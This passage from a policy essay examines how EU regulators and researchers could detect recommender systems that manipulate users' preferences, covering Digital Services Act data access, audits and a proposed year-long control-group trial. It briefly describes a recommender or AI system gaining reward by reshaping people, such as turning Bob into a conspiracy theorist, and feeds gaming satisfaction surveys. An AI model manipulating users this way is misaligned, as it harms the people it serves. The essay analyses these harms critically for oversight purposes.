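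EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where EU_θ is the total value expected when θ does the judging. The feed that changed Jonas fails, because his original preferences count against it. Maria's passes only if her original self would have thought birdwatching no worse than whatever she would otherwise have done. If she would have resented losing her Saturdays, it fails as well. In many of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes.

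In one of the paper's examples, an AI system gains by turning a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, much as the long-horizon feed gains by converting its user. If the story is changed but the mathematics is kept the same, the influence can look desirable. Maria's and Jonas's click records could likewise be identical, with no interest at first and a strong interest later. So regulators can't show by measurement alone that a change was wrongful.

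A regulator's most workable approach seems to be to ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, and to use injury to health as a separate ground for people like Jonas. Neither test requires an official to decide which political opinions or hobbies are good for people. Under the Article 5 ban, an authority would still have to prove significant harm.

### What regulators and researchers can obtain

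Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give regulators the data they need to check compliance. The Commission, or the national regulator where the platform is established, can also order the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The explanation could reveal how far into the future the recommender is trained to optimise and which metrics the platform uses to choose between versions.

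Outside researchers have a separate route. As CRC, Bulgaria's communications regulator, explains, they have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and need the data to study risks in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what they can request, including:

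- the content each user saw and how she reacted
- the data used to personalise recommendations
- the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a service

A preference model like Carroll's needs the histories. The test results could include a company's unpublished comparisons, such as the one TikTok could have made with its 10% control group, if that group included Europeans. A platform can't automatically refuse to provide this data on commercial grounds, though it can ask for stricter security.

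A platform can, however, object that the data don't exist. If it has never asked its users which changes they would welcome, it has no answers to hand over. Access to data also doesn't let researchers alter anyone's feed. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes another difficulty, a "data standoff" in which researchers must specify the data they want before they can see what there is. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete.

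Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, expected a slow start, with the first decisions in late February 2026. When they met with platforms, some companies preferred a model in which researchers state hypotheses and the companies test them, while others alluded to legal action. Pierri and colleagues also report that researchers often need data to win a grant and a grant to get through the application for data.

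Article 37 requires yearly independent audits. Auditors have struggled to judge whether a feed's controls work, but checking that a company assigned users to groups at random is much more routine. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run control groups for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. It also recommends that companies disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that design recommenders, which would help expose an incentive that comes from choosing between models.

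None of these powers expressly lets a regulator assign users to different feeds. The most likely route is Article 35, which lists testing recommender systems as a way to reduce risk. The Commission could also accept a trial as part of a platform's binding commitments.

### A test with control groups

Many platforms already keep a group of users on an older design for comparison. That shows whether recent changes made things worse, but not whether the older feed was harmless. A trial aimed at Russell's argument would randomly assign consenting new users to one of three feeds for a year:

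- the platform's usual feed
- the same feed trained only on immediate responses, with engineers also choosing between versions by immediate responses
- a feed of random items from the same catalogue

A difference in effects between the usual feed and the random one would show that personalised ranking changes people. Comparing the usual feed with the immediate-response one would show whether rewarding later engagement adds to the change. No published experiment on real users has established this. The immediate-response feed would not be a neutral baseline because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system with a short horizon may favour clickbait, ignoring the trust it loses later.

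Before the trial, participants would say what interests them, how they feel and which changes in themselves they would welcome or regret. They would answer again after three, six and twelve months, and once more some months after the trial. Once a month, everyone would see the same small set of randomly chosen items, so that differences in clicks on them would reflect the people rather than their feeds. Researchers could fit the same click model to each group's reactions and see whether users of the usual feed had become easier to predict.

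Suppose that after a year 6% of people with the usual feed had changed in a way they had said they would regret, compared with 4% of people with the immediate-response feed. If the usual feed prevented no such changes, it caused about a third of the changes among its users. This evidence should be enough for a case about the risks of a service, but it would be little help to an individual seeking damages, because nobody could say which users' changes the feed had caused.

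The trial would need around 17,400 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. With the same dropout rate, the trial would have to start with about 235,000 people, or 0.14% of TikTok's EU users. Paying each of them €5 for the first survey would cost about €1.2 million. If the random feed cut viewing by 35%, as in India, the platform would lose less than 0.02% of its EU viewing time. Detecting an effect a third as large would take nine times as many people.

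The ethical objection is more serious than the cost. A random feed shows some people fewer toxic posts but shows others more. In Kalra's trial, the users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 a month instead of 10. The Indian users had agreed to experiments only through the platform's terms of service, which would be a weak basis for a trial about manipulation. Asking for proper consent is better, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Children would need additional safeguards, and excluding them would omit the users regulators worry about most.

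Participants would also use other apps, making differences between the groups harder to detect. People who disliked their assigned feed might leave the platform, so researchers would have to survey everyone they had assigned, including those who left.

The trial itself could change the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social good made a platform more engaging after the campaign ended, because the recommender had learned from people's behavior during it. Each of the three feeds would therefore need its own training data, which would have to exclude the monthly test items.

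A platform that ran the trial alone could influence the result in many ways, for instance by making its usual feed gentler for the year. Auditors could check for this by comparing the trial's feed with the one everybody else was getting. Researchers can avoid the problem on an open network, where they can build the competing feeds themselves. Researchers who did this in an eight-week experiment on Bluesky found that engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content (Northwestern University, 2026). But results from Bluesky can't show what TikTok's recommender has learned to do.

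If regulators judged platforms by such surveys, companies would also have a reason to train their feeds to improve the answers. A feed could do that by serving people better or by lowering their expectations. Changing the questions each year and keeping individual answers from the engineers would make the second harder.
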